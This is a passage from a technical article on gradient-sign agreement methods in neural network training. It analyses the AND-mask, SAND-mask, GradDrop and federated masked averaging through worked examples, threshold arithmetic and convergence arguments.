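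Sign descent, which replaces each gradient component by its sign, has the same problem. Shulgin, Laing and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* that rotating an optimisation problem changes the path of sign descent. In their tests, sign descent did worse after they rotated a problem with a diagonal Hessian and very unequal curvatures. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that alignment with the axes matters most for the directions of large curvature.

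The coordinates of a neural network are only partly arbitrary. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons of a hidden layer would change what the network computes. But rotating the input features and the first layer's weights together would change the gradient signs in that layer without changing any output. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) objects to optimisers that treat each coordinate separately because they train two equivalent descriptions of a model differently.

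Parascandolo and colleagues compared gradients component by component because a single similarity measure for the whole gradient could not show which patterns in the network agree. This is reasonable if patterns correspond to individual parameters. But if a pattern is spread over many parameters that also serve other patterns, the sign of any one component is weak evidence about that pattern.

### Signs from small batches

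So far we have assumed exact gradients, but a gradient component computed on a small batch can have a different sign from the same component computed on all of an environment's data.

The risk that noise flips the sign of a gradient component depends on the component's size relative to the noise. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) bounds this risk for noise that is symmetric with a single peak. If the component is twice the standard deviation of the noise, its sign is wrong at most 5.6% of the time. The limit rises to 21% if the two are equal, and to 47% if the component is a tenth of the standard deviation. Near a minimum the true gradients shrink while the noise usually doesn't, so the signs become closer to random as training converges.

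Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, measured how often gradient signs disagree in pre-trained networks. For a sample of parameters, they compared the gradient's sign on one batch with its sign on the full training set, and weighted each mismatch by the size of the full gradient. Random signs would score 0.5 on average.

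| Model | Task | Batch size | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (images) | Aircraft | 32 | 0.439 |
| ResNet18 (images) | Flowers | 32 | 0.457 |
| ViT-Base (images) | Flowers | 32 | 0.476 |
| ViT-Base (images) | Aircraft | 32 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa-Base (text) | RTE | 8 | 0.429 |
| RoBERTa-Base (text) | CB | 8 | 0.145 |

RTE and CB both test whether one statement follows from another. In each row, the batch and the full set come from the same dataset, so these mismatches arise without any difference between environments. The mismatch for RTE also varied widely between batches. In the worst tenth it was about 0.87 or more, so most of the weighted signs were wrong.

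The image results are close to the worst possible. The flower training set has 1,632 images, or 51 batches. If the batch gradients were pure normally distributed noise, each would still slightly resemble the full gradient, because the full gradient includes it, and the expected mismatch would be (1 − 1/√51)/2 = 0.43. The mismatch on the flowers was higher than that for both networks, so one batch of 32 images carried almost no information about the gradient signs in these networks.

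Suppose three environments have the same true sign for a parameter, and each estimate is independently right with probability 0.524, the ViT figure for flowers. All three estimates agree with probability 0.524³ + 0.476³ = 0.252, compared with 0.25 for three coin tosses. When they agree, the sign is wrong 43% of the time. A full-agreement rule would freeze this parameter in about three steps out of four, and whether it froze or moved the parameter would depend little on whether the environments share a pattern.

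### How many votes a sign needs

More data per environment would help, and there is a simple bound on how much. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, estimate gradient signs in order to carry the effects of fine-tuning from one pre-trained model to another. They take the sign of the gradient for each of N examples and go with the majority. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and p is more than ½, the majority is right with probability at least

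1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

To guarantee 95%, N must be at least ln(20)/(2(p − ½)²), or about 1.5/(p − ½)². With p = 0.6, that is 150 votes. The votes can also be batches instead of single examples. With p = 0.855, the RoBERTa figure for CB, 12 batches of 8 are enough. With p = 0.524, it takes about 2,600 batches of 32, or 83,000 images, which is 51 times the size of the flower training set. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation to the vote count puts the requirement nearer 1,200 batches. Either number is far out of reach for a rule that needs fresh signs at every training step. (Each figure for p here is a weighted average over many parameters, so a particular parameter may need far fewer votes or far more.)

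The bound also fails if a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. Rinaldi and colleagues rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, and *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that voting does not help for arbitrary noise. Suppose 90% of examples have a gradient of −1 and the other 10% have a gradient of 20. The average is 1.1, so the correct sign is positive, but a single example has that sign only 10% of the time, and adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

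Averaging gradients within batches before voting solves this. Safaryan and Richtárik show that if a batch has more than 2σ²/g² examples, its average gradient component has the right sign more than half the time, whatever the shape of the noise. Here g is the true component and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. In the example with nine small gradients and one large one, 66 examples per batch are enough. For a component a tenth the size of its noise, the batch needs just over 200 examples.

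It isn't clear that the sign of the average gradient is always a better target than the majority sign. In transfer experiments by Rinaldi and colleagues, majority voting led to higher accuracy on every dataset they tried, which they attribute to outliers. But *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) shows that when data sources differ, sign-voting methods settle where the median of the gradients is zero, which can be a point where the average loss could still fall.

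Noise also makes disagreement between environments hard to interpret. *GRAIN* (2026), which presents a method for combining gradients from groups of examples, observes that any grouping, even by arbitrary index number, can produce opposing gradients. Gradients computed on two random halves of one hospital's scans will differ in many signs. Disagreement between two hospitals' gradients is evidence of a difference between the hospitals only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between random halves of the same size.

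## The AND-mask and the strictness of its threshold

The AND-mask keeps the ordinary average gradient but sets a component to zero unless enough environments agree on its sign. One training step of Parascandolo and colleagues' rule works like this:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each of the d environments, using a batch of that environment's data.
2. For each component, replace the d gradients by their signs, which are +1, −1 or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0.
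3. Add up the signs. The component passes if the absolute value of the sum is at least τd, where the agreement threshold τ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Average the d gradients as usual, then set every component that failed to zero.
5. As an option, enlarge the surviving components of each layer, multiplying them by the number of components in the layer divided by the number that survived.
6. Give the result to the optimiser, which updates the parameters.

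In symbols, component j of the mask is 1 if

τd ≤ |Σₑ sign([∇Lₑ]ⱼ)|

and 0 otherwise, and the optimiser receives the mask times the average gradient. With τ = 1, the rule gives the following results on the running example:

| Parameter | Signs | Sum | Average | After the AND-mask | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + + + | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b | + + + | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
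| c | + + − | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent now lowers a and b by 0.1 and leaves c unchanged. To first order, the losses in environments 1, 2 and 3 fall by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.37, and the pooled loss falls by 0.20, compared with 0.24 without the mask. At τ = 1, each surviving component has the same sign in every environment, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent never raises the loss in any of them. Lower thresholds do not guarantee this.

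Unlike the geometric mean, the mask treats b the same as a, although environment 3 supplies 93% of b's gradient. The AND-mask ignores the sizes of the gradients when it tests for agreement, so a shortcut that is strong in one environment gets a full update if the other environments happen to have tiny gradients of the same sign.

The mask is also discontinuous, unlike the geometric mean. If environment 3's gradient for c were 0.001, c would pass the mask with an average gradient of 0.67. If it were −0.001, the mask would set the result to 0. A gradient too small to matter in the average can therefore determine whether the parameter moves, and small gradients have the least reliable signs.

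### From τ to a number of environments

Suppose p environments have the majority sign for a component and the other d − p have the opposite sign. The absolute sum of the signs is then p − (d − p) = 2p − d. The component passes if 2p − d ≥ τd, which means that p must be at least

t = d(τ + 1)/2

rounded up to a whole number. It is easy to mistake τ for the fraction of environments that must agree, but that fraction is (τ + 1)/2. A threshold of 0.5 requires 75% agreement, and a rule that requires 80% has a threshold of 0.6.

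With five environments and τ = 0.4, t is 3.5, so four environments must agree. The mistaken reading would require only two, which would let every component through, because at least three of five non-zero signs always match. Vera, González and Rey Vega (2023), in *Invariant Representations in Deep Learning for Optoacoustic Imaging*, applied the mask to a medical imaging problem with five environments and interpreted the threshold correctly. The signs can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and components with these splits pass the mask for τ up to 1, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. They therefore tested only τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.8, which require four and five matching signs.

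The next table gives the requirement for several numbers of environments, assuming that no gradient is exactly zero. The last column is the chance that a component passes if its signs are independent coin tosses.

| Environments | τ | Must agree | Random signs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no requirement | 100% |
| 2 | above 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 to 1/3 | no requirement | 100% |
| 3 | above 1/3 | 3 | 25% |
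| 5 | 0 to 0.2 | no requirement | 100% |
| 5 | above 0.2, up to 0.6 | 4 | 38% |
| 5 | above 0.6 | 5 | 6% |
| 32 | 0 | no requirement | 100% |
| 32 | above 0, up to 1/16 | 17 | 86% |
| 32 | above 7/16, up to 1/2 | 24 | 0.7% |
| 32 | above 15/16 | 32 | 5 in 10 billion |

With two environments, any τ above 0 requires all gradient signs to agree. With three, the only choice is between ordinary training and unanimity, and someone who searches evenly over τ from 0 to 1 will run ordinary training in a third of the trials without noticing. The threshold allows finer control only with many environments. With 32, each increase of 1/16 requires one more matching sign.

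Exact zeros loosen the rule because a zero adds nothing to the sum of signs, and so counts as half an agreeing environment. In the example of the two chess books, the gradients for following arrows were 3 and 0, so their signs sum to 1. Requiring unanimity blocks them, but any τ up to 0.5 lets them through, and their average is 1.5, compared with 1 for chess. In networks with ReLU neurons, where zeros are common, a moderate threshold with few environments can admit patterns that exist in only one environment.

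### Agreement by chance

If a component's gradient has a random sign in each environment, the first sign can be either one, and each of the others matches it with probability ½, so all d environments agree with probability 2^(1−d). In a layer with a million such components, about 250,000 pass with three environments and about 62,500 with five. With 32 environments, it would take more than 2,000 such layers for one component to pass on average.

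Unanimity is weak evidence of a shared pattern when there are few environments, and so demanding when there are many that genuine patterns fail too. Suppose all 32 environments share the true sign of a component, and each batch shows that sign with probability 0.855, the best rate in Tomihari and Sato's measurements. All 32 signs match only 0.7% of the time. If 24 matching signs are enough, the component passes 97% of the time, while a component with random signs passes 0.7% of the time. No threshold does nearly as well with three environments. Requiring unanimity there passes 63% of such genuine components and 25% of random ones.

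In practice, the best threshold varies as much as this arithmetic would suggest. Parascandolo and colleagues found that τ = 1 worked best on their synthetic spirals. For photographs with some wrong labels, they treated each image in a batch of 80 as its own environment, and τ = 0.2 worked best. That threshold requires at least 48 matching signs out of 80, which about 9% of components with random signs would reach. Vera and colleagues found that τ = 0.4 gave better images when the errors in sensor position were small, while τ = 0.8 did better on three of four quality measures when the errors were larger than any in training.

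### A guarantee of convergence

Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the masked gradient must become small at some point if each environment's gradient uses all of that environment's data and the learning rate is small enough. This addresses the concern that a mask that changes at every step might keep training from ever settling.

Write M for the masked average gradient and ‖M‖² for the sum of its squared components. Suppose the pooled gradient never changes by more than K times the distance that the parameters move. A standard inequality then limits the loss after a step of −ηM:

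L(new θ) ≤ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ)·M + ½Kη²‖M‖²

The mask contains only zeros and ones, so each component of M is either equal to the corresponding component of ∇L or zero. The product ∇L(θ)·M is therefore just ‖M‖². If η is at most 1/K, the last term is at most half as large as the one before it, which leaves

L(new θ) ≤ L(θ) − ½η‖M‖²

Each step thus lowers the pooled loss by at least ½η‖M‖². The loss starts at L(θ₀) and cannot fall below zero, so the reductions over k steps add up to at most L(θ₀). The smallest ‖M‖² among those steps can be no larger than their average, and so

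smallest ‖M‖² ≤ 2L(θ₀)/(ηk)

With a starting loss of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, at least one of the first 10,000 steps has ‖M‖² of 0.004 or less.

A small masked gradient need not mean that training has found a minimum, because M is also zero wherever the mask blocks every component. In Safaryan and Richtárik's least-squares example, full agreement blocks both components at (1, 1), so the guarantee is met before the parameters move, with the pooled loss at 1 instead of 0. The theorem therefore allows training to end in a dead zone, where a mask blocks updates although the average loss could still fall.

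The proof also does not cover how people usually train networks. Small batches make the mask random, and Adam does not step along −M. The optional rescaling also tightens the condition on the learning rate. If 1% of a layer survives the mask, rescaling multiplies its gradient by 100, and the learning rate has to be 100 times smaller for the same proof to work.

### What happens to random gradients

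The second theoretical result concerns gradients with no shared pattern. Parascandolo and colleagues assume that every gradient component is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over d environments reduces the variance to 1/d, so the averaged gradient, with n components, has an expected squared length of n/d, which only halves when the number of environments doubles.

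Under unanimity, a component has to survive first, with probability 2^(1−d). The survivors are larger than a typical average, because d numbers with the same sign do not cancel. Their sizes have a mean of √(2/π) and a mean square of 1, so the average has a mean square of

2/π + (1 − 2/π)/d

which never exceeds 1. Multiplying by the survival probability gives the expected squared length per component, which shrinks exponentially as d grows:

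| Environments | Plain average | After the mask | After the mask and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.044 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 345 |

The exponential rate makes little difference when there are few environments. With three, the mask removes three quarters of the random components but only 43% of their combined squared length, because it keeps the largest ones.

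For thresholds below unanimity, the argument replaces 2^(1−d) with the probability that at least t signs match. This probability still falls exponentially with d if t is a fixed share of d above one half. At 80% agreement, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 1.21 for each added environment, ignoring slower-changing terms. (The last line of the printed proof gives this factor as 2 − q, which would make the bound grow. It should be 2/q, where q is about 1.65 at 80% agreement.) A bare-majority threshold, however, lets most random components through. With 32 environments, 86% of them have at least 17 matching signs, and this share rises towards 100% as d increases.

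Parascandolo and colleagues checked the result numerically with 3,000 parameters and an 80% agreement threshold. With more than 100 examples, each acting as an environment, the masked gradient was zero every time. This matches the theory, by which the chance that any of the 3,000 components survives at 100 examples is about 3 in a million.

Rescaling reverses the benefit, as the last column of the table shows. In a large layer of pure noise with five environments, about one component in 16 survives, and rescaling multiplies it by 16. The squared length ends up at 11 per component, more than 50 times its value without a mask. Rescaling makes sense if the surviving components are mostly signal and the mask has only slowed training, but it amplifies noise if they are mostly chance agreements.

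Adam undoes much of the theorem in a different way, because a mask that makes a noisy component smaller on average also shrinks the number that Adam divides it by. With Adam's default settings, the typical step for pure noise is about 0.23 times the learning rate, with or without the mask, as long as the component passes the mask often enough to keep the running average up to date. When three environments must agree unanimously, it passes a quarter of the time, which is often enough. Under Adam, the mask protects against such noise only when the component almost never passes.

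Momentum weakens the mask further. Adam steps along a running average of past gradients, so a parameter can keep moving after the mask has set its current gradient to zero. The mask freezes the parameter immediately only if it is applied after Adam computes its step.

### The cost of separate gradients

In theory, the AND-mask adds very little overhead. Splitting a batch of 320 examples into 32 environments of 10 does not change the number of examples the network processes, and counting signs adds little to the work of computing gradients. Parascandolo and colleagues state that time and memory grow linearly with the number of examples, as in ordinary gradient descent. The method needs only two running totals per parameter, one for the gradients and one for their signs, so it does not have to store all d gradients.

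The practical obstacle is that the fast routines in PyTorch and similar frameworks add up the gradients of all examples in a batch before a user can inspect them, which loses the individual signs. In a question on PyTorch's forum, *Masking the gradients before the update*, a user asks how to apply the mask without writing a custom training loop. The notebook code quoted there computes one environment's gradient at a time in a loop and then stacks the results. This is tolerable with three environments, but if every image in a batch of 80 is its own environment, it takes 80 small backward passes, which use a graphics processor inefficiently.

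### A mask over time

For an experiment on the video game CoinRun, Parascandolo and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing signs between training steps. Each batch comes from one randomly chosen level of the game, out of 64, so the framework can sum its gradients as usual. The algorithm adds a running average of signs to Adam:

1. Update Adam's two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square.
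2. Update the average sign, a, for each component: new a = β₃ × old a + (1 − β₃) × sign of the current gradient.
3. Let the component pass if |a| is at least τ.
4. Take Adam's usual step for the components that pass, and none for the rest.

The mask here comes after Adam's averages, so a blocked parameter really does stay where it is, apart from weight decay.

An automatic search over 1,024 trials chose τ and β₃ along with the other settings. The five best runs had τ between 0.36 and 0.47 and β₃ between 0.65 and 0.86. The best run used τ = 0.36 and β₃ = 0.79, which makes the average sign roughly equivalent statistically to an average over 8 or 9 equally weighted levels. These settings are lenient, since about 30% of components with random signs would pass at any given step.

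They also let a single level set the direction of a step against all the earlier ones. Suppose a component has had a gradient of 1 for many steps, so that its average sign is close to 1, and the next level has a gradient of −1. The average sign drops to 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, and the component still passes. But in the best run Adam's average put a weight of 0.79 on the current gradient, so m becomes 0.21 − 0.79 = −0.58, and the parameter moves in the direction that fits only the latest level. The algorithm tests whether the signs have been consistent, but not whether the step agrees with them. A second negative gradient would bring the average sign down to 0.25 and block the component.

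Comparing signs over time mixes disagreement between environments with disagreement caused by the parameters moving between steps. Signs can change because training has stepped over a minimum, even if every level has the same loss surface. Agreement over time can also be useful even if it gives no information about environments. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) argues that gradient components which stay consistent between iterations tend to carry signal, while rapidly changing ones are mostly noise. It also points out that the Rprop algorithm of 1993 already adjusted step sizes by the consistency of signs. The paper's method damps the updates to whole blocks of parameters according to how well the current gradient matches the momentum, which biases the update but makes training considerably more stable.

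*Cautious Optimizers* (2024) uses a simpler test: it blocks a component if the optimiser's proposed step would go against the current gradient. It then raises the learning rate by roughly the inverse of the fraction of components left unblocked, much as the AND-mask's rescaling does within each layer. Neither method needs environment labels. If the mask over time helps on CoinRun, part of the gain could therefore come from less noisy optimisation rather than from agreement between levels. Training the same algorithm on batches that mix the levels would distinguish the two explanations.

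### Settings that matter in practice

For new data, Parascandolo and colleagues recommend in their code repository a wide search over the learning rate, from 0.0001 to 1, because masking removes much of the gradient. In the experiment with wrong labels, the best learning rate was 0.005 with the mask and 0.001 without it. They also recommend including rescaling as an option in the search, though they call it "pretty extreme". The paper suggests that very large layers may need milder rescaling or a cap on gradient size. If the mask removes a layer's entire gradient, the rescaling factor would be infinite, and the code leaves that gradient at zero.

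Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, matters more here than in ordinary training. The repository's suggested values run from 0.00001 up to 1, far above the usual range, and its code applies the decay after the mask so that it also shrinks the parameters the mask blocks. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, a parameter that never passes the mask loses half its value in about 700 steps. Without decay it would keep its value indefinitely, including any tendency to follow shortcuts that came from its random initialisation. Parascandolo and colleagues give this as the reason penalties on large weights made the mask more reliable on the spirals.

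The order matters because including the penalty in each environment's loss would add the same term to all d gradients, which could make them agree where the gradients from the data alone would not. Where the gradients still disagreed, the mask would block the decay along with the rest of the gradient.

For noisy data with few environments, the repository recommends returning to the geometric mean, although this makes the gradients even smaller. The recommendation is consistent with the survival probabilities, since a quarter of random components pass the sign test with three environments, and the geometric mean at least shrinks those whose sizes are very unequal, as it did with b. The repository warns that τ = 1 may suit some synthetic problems but be too strict for real ones, and recommends searching over τ too.

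## Softer rules for components that disagree

When gradient signs disagree, the AND-mask leaves the parameter unchanged. Shahtalebi and colleagues object that this can stall training before it finds a good solution. Their SAND-mask, short for "smoothed AND", replaces the yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. Other methods update these parameters randomly, choose one of the competing signs at random, or shrink the update without reducing it to zero.

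### Dead zones

The argument of Shahtalebi and colleagues starts from their count of sign patterns. Only two of the 2^d patterns are unanimous, so a full-agreement rule blocks a share of

(2^d − 2)/2^d

of them, which is 50% with two environments and 99.8% with ten.

This is how often a component is blocked only if all sign patterns are equally likely, as they would be for unrelated environments. Environments that share a task usually have related gradients. If ten environments have the same true sign and each batch shows it with probability 0.9, the rule blocks the component 65% of the time. With exact gradients, the formula can be much further from the actual share. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the signs for a model that uses only the shortcut disagree only at weights between 0.952 and 0.976. Adding eight environments with noise levels between those of the original two would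 not widen that interval, although the formula's share would rise from 50% to 99.8%. The formula also applies to one component at a time, and training stops only where the mask blocks every component.

Dead zones do exist, though. Shahtalebi and colleagues illustrate them with a toy problem of two loss landscapes, and test whether masked training relies on momentum, is sensitive to noise and depends on its initialisation. The one-parameter losses from earlier, θ² and θ²(θ − 2)², show how all three problems arise. Both are zero at θ = 0, and their gradients have opposite signs between θ = 1 and θ = 2.

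Under the full-agreement rule, a parameter that starts between 0 and 1 reaches the shared minimum, while one that starts between 1 and 2 never moves. If it starts above 2 and takes small steps, it stops just below 2. Momentum can carry the parameter across the dead zone between 1 and 2, but only if it arrives fast enough. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, a run that starts at 2.5 crosses the dead zone and ends at 0, while a run that starts at 2.1 stops at 1.39.

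At θ = 1.5 the true gradients are 3 and −1.5, and because their signs differ, training with exact gradients stays stuck. If each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the two signs match by chance in about 17% of steps, and nearly nine in ten of those steps go towards the minimum. Noisy training therefore tends to escape, and larger batches would make the result worse here because they make the signs more reliable.

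### The SAND-mask

The SAND-mask multiplies each component of the average gradient by

w = max(0, tanh((k/σ²) × (|s| − τ)))

Here s is the average of the d signs, so |s| is 1 when they all match. The agreement threshold is τ, so |s| − τ is positive only if agreement exceeds it. Dividing by σ², the variance of the d gradients for that component, makes the result small when the gradients differ in size. The constant k sets how steeply the weight rises. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the weight below 1, and the maximum turns negative values into zero.

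With τ = 0.9 and k = 1, the running example gives:

| Parameter | Agreement of signs | Variance | Weight | Average | After the SAND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b | 1 | 1.62 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

The main change from the AND-mask is in b, whose update is even smaller than the geometric mean's 0.30. The disputed parameter c still gets no update.

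The SAND-mask blocks every component that the AND-mask blocks at the same threshold, because it gives a component a weight above zero only if |s| is greater than τ, and every such component also passes the AND-mask. Its dead zones are therefore at least as large, and its smoothing only reduces updates that the AND-mask would have made in full. Component c gets a weight above zero only if τ is below 1/3. At τ = 0.2, b and c both get a weight of 0.46.

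The discontinuity also remains, because the formula still uses signs. If environment 3's gradient for c were 0.001 instead of −0.1, c would have a weight of 0.42 and a masked gradient of 0.28. At −0.001, the masked gradient would be 0. This jump is smaller than the AND-mask's drop from 0.67 to 0.

At τ = 1 the formula gives every component a weight of zero, because agreement can never exceed 1 and |s| − τ is therefore at most zero. The paper lists 1 as the default. The code in DomainBed, the benchmark software by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, has the same default, which would leave the network untrained apart from any weight decay. Its random search avoids the problem in practice by drawing τ from between 0 and 1. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a comparison of OOD methods, also uses a default of 1 for the AND-mask, where that value is valid, and searches from 0.5 to 1. With three training environments this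 search has no effect, since every threshold above 1/3 requires all three to agree.

Unlike the calculation above, the DomainBed code sets k to 10 by default, estimates the variance by dividing by d − 1, and then divides each layer's gradient by the layer's average weight. Before that final division, b has a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.06. The code also passes the masked gradient to Adam, which would cancel a steady weight of 0.06 just as it cancels a steady reduction by the geometric mean.

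A more basic difficulty is that the variance depends on the scale of the gradients. If b's gradients were a tenth of their size, at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.28, they would be just as uneven, but their variance would be a hundred times smaller and b would get a weight of almost 1. Gradients usually shrink during training, so differences in magnitude affect the weight less and the SAND-mask turns into an AND-mask. In large networks, where gradients of 0.001 or less are common, it may behave like one from the start. Dividing the variance by the squared average gradient would remove the dependence on scale. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses another smooth weight based on variance, which falls exponentially as the gradients diverge.

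It isn't clear that using magnitudes helps. In their transfer experiments, Rinaldi and colleagues also tried a mask with a weight near 1 only where signs matched and magnitudes were large. It consistently did worse than plain sign agreement and performed about as well as the model with nothing transferred. This result is only loosely relevant to the SAND-mask, which favours components of similar size rather than large ones.

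Shahtalebi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. A mask sets how far each parameter moves at each step, but it doesn't indicate when to stop training. Once the model has learned what the environments share, the gradients for that shared pattern are small, and any other gradients that still pass the mask, by chance or because the magnitude test has weakened, have more influence. Accuracy on held-out data from the training environments is a poor guide to when to stop, because shortcuts raise it too.

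### Zeroing or randomising

In *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021), Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues compared two treatments of components whose gradients differ in sign. One of these, Agr-Sum, adds up a component's gradients if all their signs match and sets the component's gradient to zero otherwise. This is the AND-mask at τ = 1 with a sum in place of an average, so a and b have a gradient of 3.0 and c does not change.

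Agr-Rand keeps the same sum for the components that agree, but gives every disputed component a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. This is meant to avoid "dead weights" that never change during training. The standard deviation is the average absolute value of the components that agree, which is 3.0 in the example. Parameter c therefore moves at random, typically further than in ordinary training, where its summed gradient is 1.9.

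In the short training runs used by Mansilla and colleagues, Agr-Rand comes close to leaving the disputed parameters unchanged, because random steps mostly cancel out over time. They trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 for up to 1,000 steps. In that time, a parameter with a steady gradient could move by about 0.01, while one with a fresh random gradient at every step would typically end up about 0.0003 from its starting point.

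This may be why the two rules performed so similarly. The experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with pre-trained weights, and three collections of images with four domains each. Each run trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four choices of test domain and 20 runs for each:

| Dataset | Pooled training | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand |
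|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 63.89 | 65.80 | 65.30 |
| VLCS | 70.66 | 70.61 | 70.45 |
| Office-Home | 44.71 | 46.09 | 46.01 |

Agr-Sum was significantly better than pooled training on six of the twelve test domains and significantly worse on one. All six gains were on PACS and Office-Home, which mix photographs with paintings, cartoons or clip art. The third dataset, VLCS, contains only photographs.

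Some of the disagreement in these datasets comes from the domains. Mansilla and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of individual images from the same class. Images from the same domain had more similar gradients than images from different domains, in every combination they tried.

They also tested whether masking helps only as regularisation. In the control runs, all three batches in a step came from one randomly chosen domain, so the masking compared gradients within that domain. On PACS, batches from three different domains gave higher accuracy than the control for three of the four test domains. This supports the idea that agreement between domains matters, but the control also limited each step to data from one domain. Three batches that each mixed all the domains would have been a cleaner comparison.

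### A lottery between signs

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, designed Gradient Sign Dropout, or GradDrop, for models with several losses, such as a network that predicts 40 attributes of a face. When gradients conflict, GradDrop keeps all the positive ones or all the negative ones and drops the rest. It keeps the positive ones with probability

P = ½ × (1 + Σg/Σ|g|)

For c, the gradients sum to 1.9 and their absolute values to 2.1, so P is 0.952. About 95% of the time GradDrop uses 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, and otherwise it uses −0.1. For a and b, P is 1, so GradDrop changes nothing. The probability of keeping a sign depends on the total size of the gradients with that sign, not on their number. With gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and −2.8, GradDrop would use the single negative gradient 93% of the time.

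Write S₊ for the sum of the positive gradients and S₋ for the combined size of the negative ones. Then P = S₊/(S₊ + S₋), and the expected result is

P × S₊ − (1 − P) × S₋ = (S₊² − S₋²)/(S₊ + S₋) = S₊ − S₋

The expected GradDrop update is the ordinary sum of the gradients. Chen and colleagues prove that, to first order, the total loss is expected to fall by as much as under ordinary gradient descent, and present this as evidence that GradDrop does not slow training. GradDrop adds noise with variance S₊ × S₋, which is zero when all signs agree and largest when strong gradients conflict.

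Because of this noise, training cannot settle at a point where nonzero gradients cancel. If two environments have gradients of 1 and −1, their average is zero and ordinary training stops, but GradDrop moves the parameter a full step in one direction or the other. Chen and colleagues prove that the update is certain to be zero only if every loss has a zero gradient, so a stable point for GradDrop must be a stable point for every loss. They demonstrated the effect on a one-parameter loss made of five sine waves, which has many local minima of varying depth. Over 200 random starts, GradDrop ended at lower losses than the other methods they tested.

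GradDrop is a weak defence against shortcuts. If arrow-following has gradients of 3 and 0 in the two chess books, there is no negative gradient to oppose it, so GradDrop makes the full update. If the environments share no minimum, the parameter jitters around the pooled solution, and a falling learning rate lets it settle there. GradDrop could help with OOD generalisation if its noise pushed training out of a patchwork solution and into a more consistent one, but it is not designed to favour agreement directly. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that ignores P and picks the sign by a fair coin toss. It generally did worse than the full method but still beat the baseline in most experiments, so some of the benefit probably comes from noise alone.

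Unlike the masks, GradDrop usually acts on the outputs of a network's last shared layer instead of the parameters, which saves computation. In domain generalisation each example belongs to only one environment, so no output receives competing gradients. For such cases Chen and colleagues multiply each gradient by the sign of its output, add the results over the batch, and compute P from those totals.

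### Smaller steps in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy for several steps and sends the change in its parameters to a server, which averages the changes. Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, treat each client as an environment. They found that the AND-mask blocked too many components and made training too slow. Slow training is a problem in this setting because every round requires communication with all participating clients.

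A forerunner, *Gradient Masked Federated Optimization* (2021), kept the hard mask but softened its effect. Its server averages the clients' parameters as usual, then takes an extra step along the masked gradient. Parameters on which the clients disagree miss only the extra step and still follow the average.

Tenison and colleagues instead use a soft mask. A component whose agreement |s| is at least τ gets its full update. Below τ, the update is multiplied by |s|. If three clients send updates proportional to the gradients in the running example, c has an agreement of 1/3, so for any τ above 1/3 its average update shrinks from 0.63 to 0.21. Parameter b gets its full update because magnitudes don't affect the mask.

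Parameter c thus moves in the direction that most clients favour, but the rule does not guarantee this. The soft mask rescales the average, and a minority of clients with large gradients can determine its sign. Gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and −2.8 give −0.29, so the parameter moves in the direction that suits only the third client.

Shrinking the update can still favour the shared pattern. In the chess example, the arrows' gradients of 3 and 0 have an agreement of ½. If τ is above ½, their average falls from 1.5 to 0.75, below the 1.0 for chess. Adam does not undo this reduction, because the mask is applied after the server's optimiser computes its update. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024), which applies the method to heating and cooling controllers, specifies this order.

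With an even number of clients, the signs of a component's updates can tie, which makes its agreement, and therefore its weight, zero. If ten clients have random signs, this happens to about a quarter of components. With two clients, agreement is either 0 or 1, so the soft mask is identical to the hard one. Tenison and colleagues state that agreement is always above zero, so that every parameter keeps updating, but this is not guaranteed unless the number of clients is odd and no update is exactly zero.

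The paper's convergence proof avoids these cases by assuming that each component passes a yes-or-no mask at random, with probability at least α and independently of the gradients. In practice, the server computes the mask from the signs of the clients' updates, so the mask is neither random nor independent of the gradients. In the proof, the number of rounds needed to reach a given bound grows as 1/α², so if only a quarter of components pass, training could take 16 times as long. Tenison and colleagues report that in experiments the soft mask consistently improved the federated algorithms they added it to, with the largest gains where the clients' data differed most.

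### The same parameter under each rule

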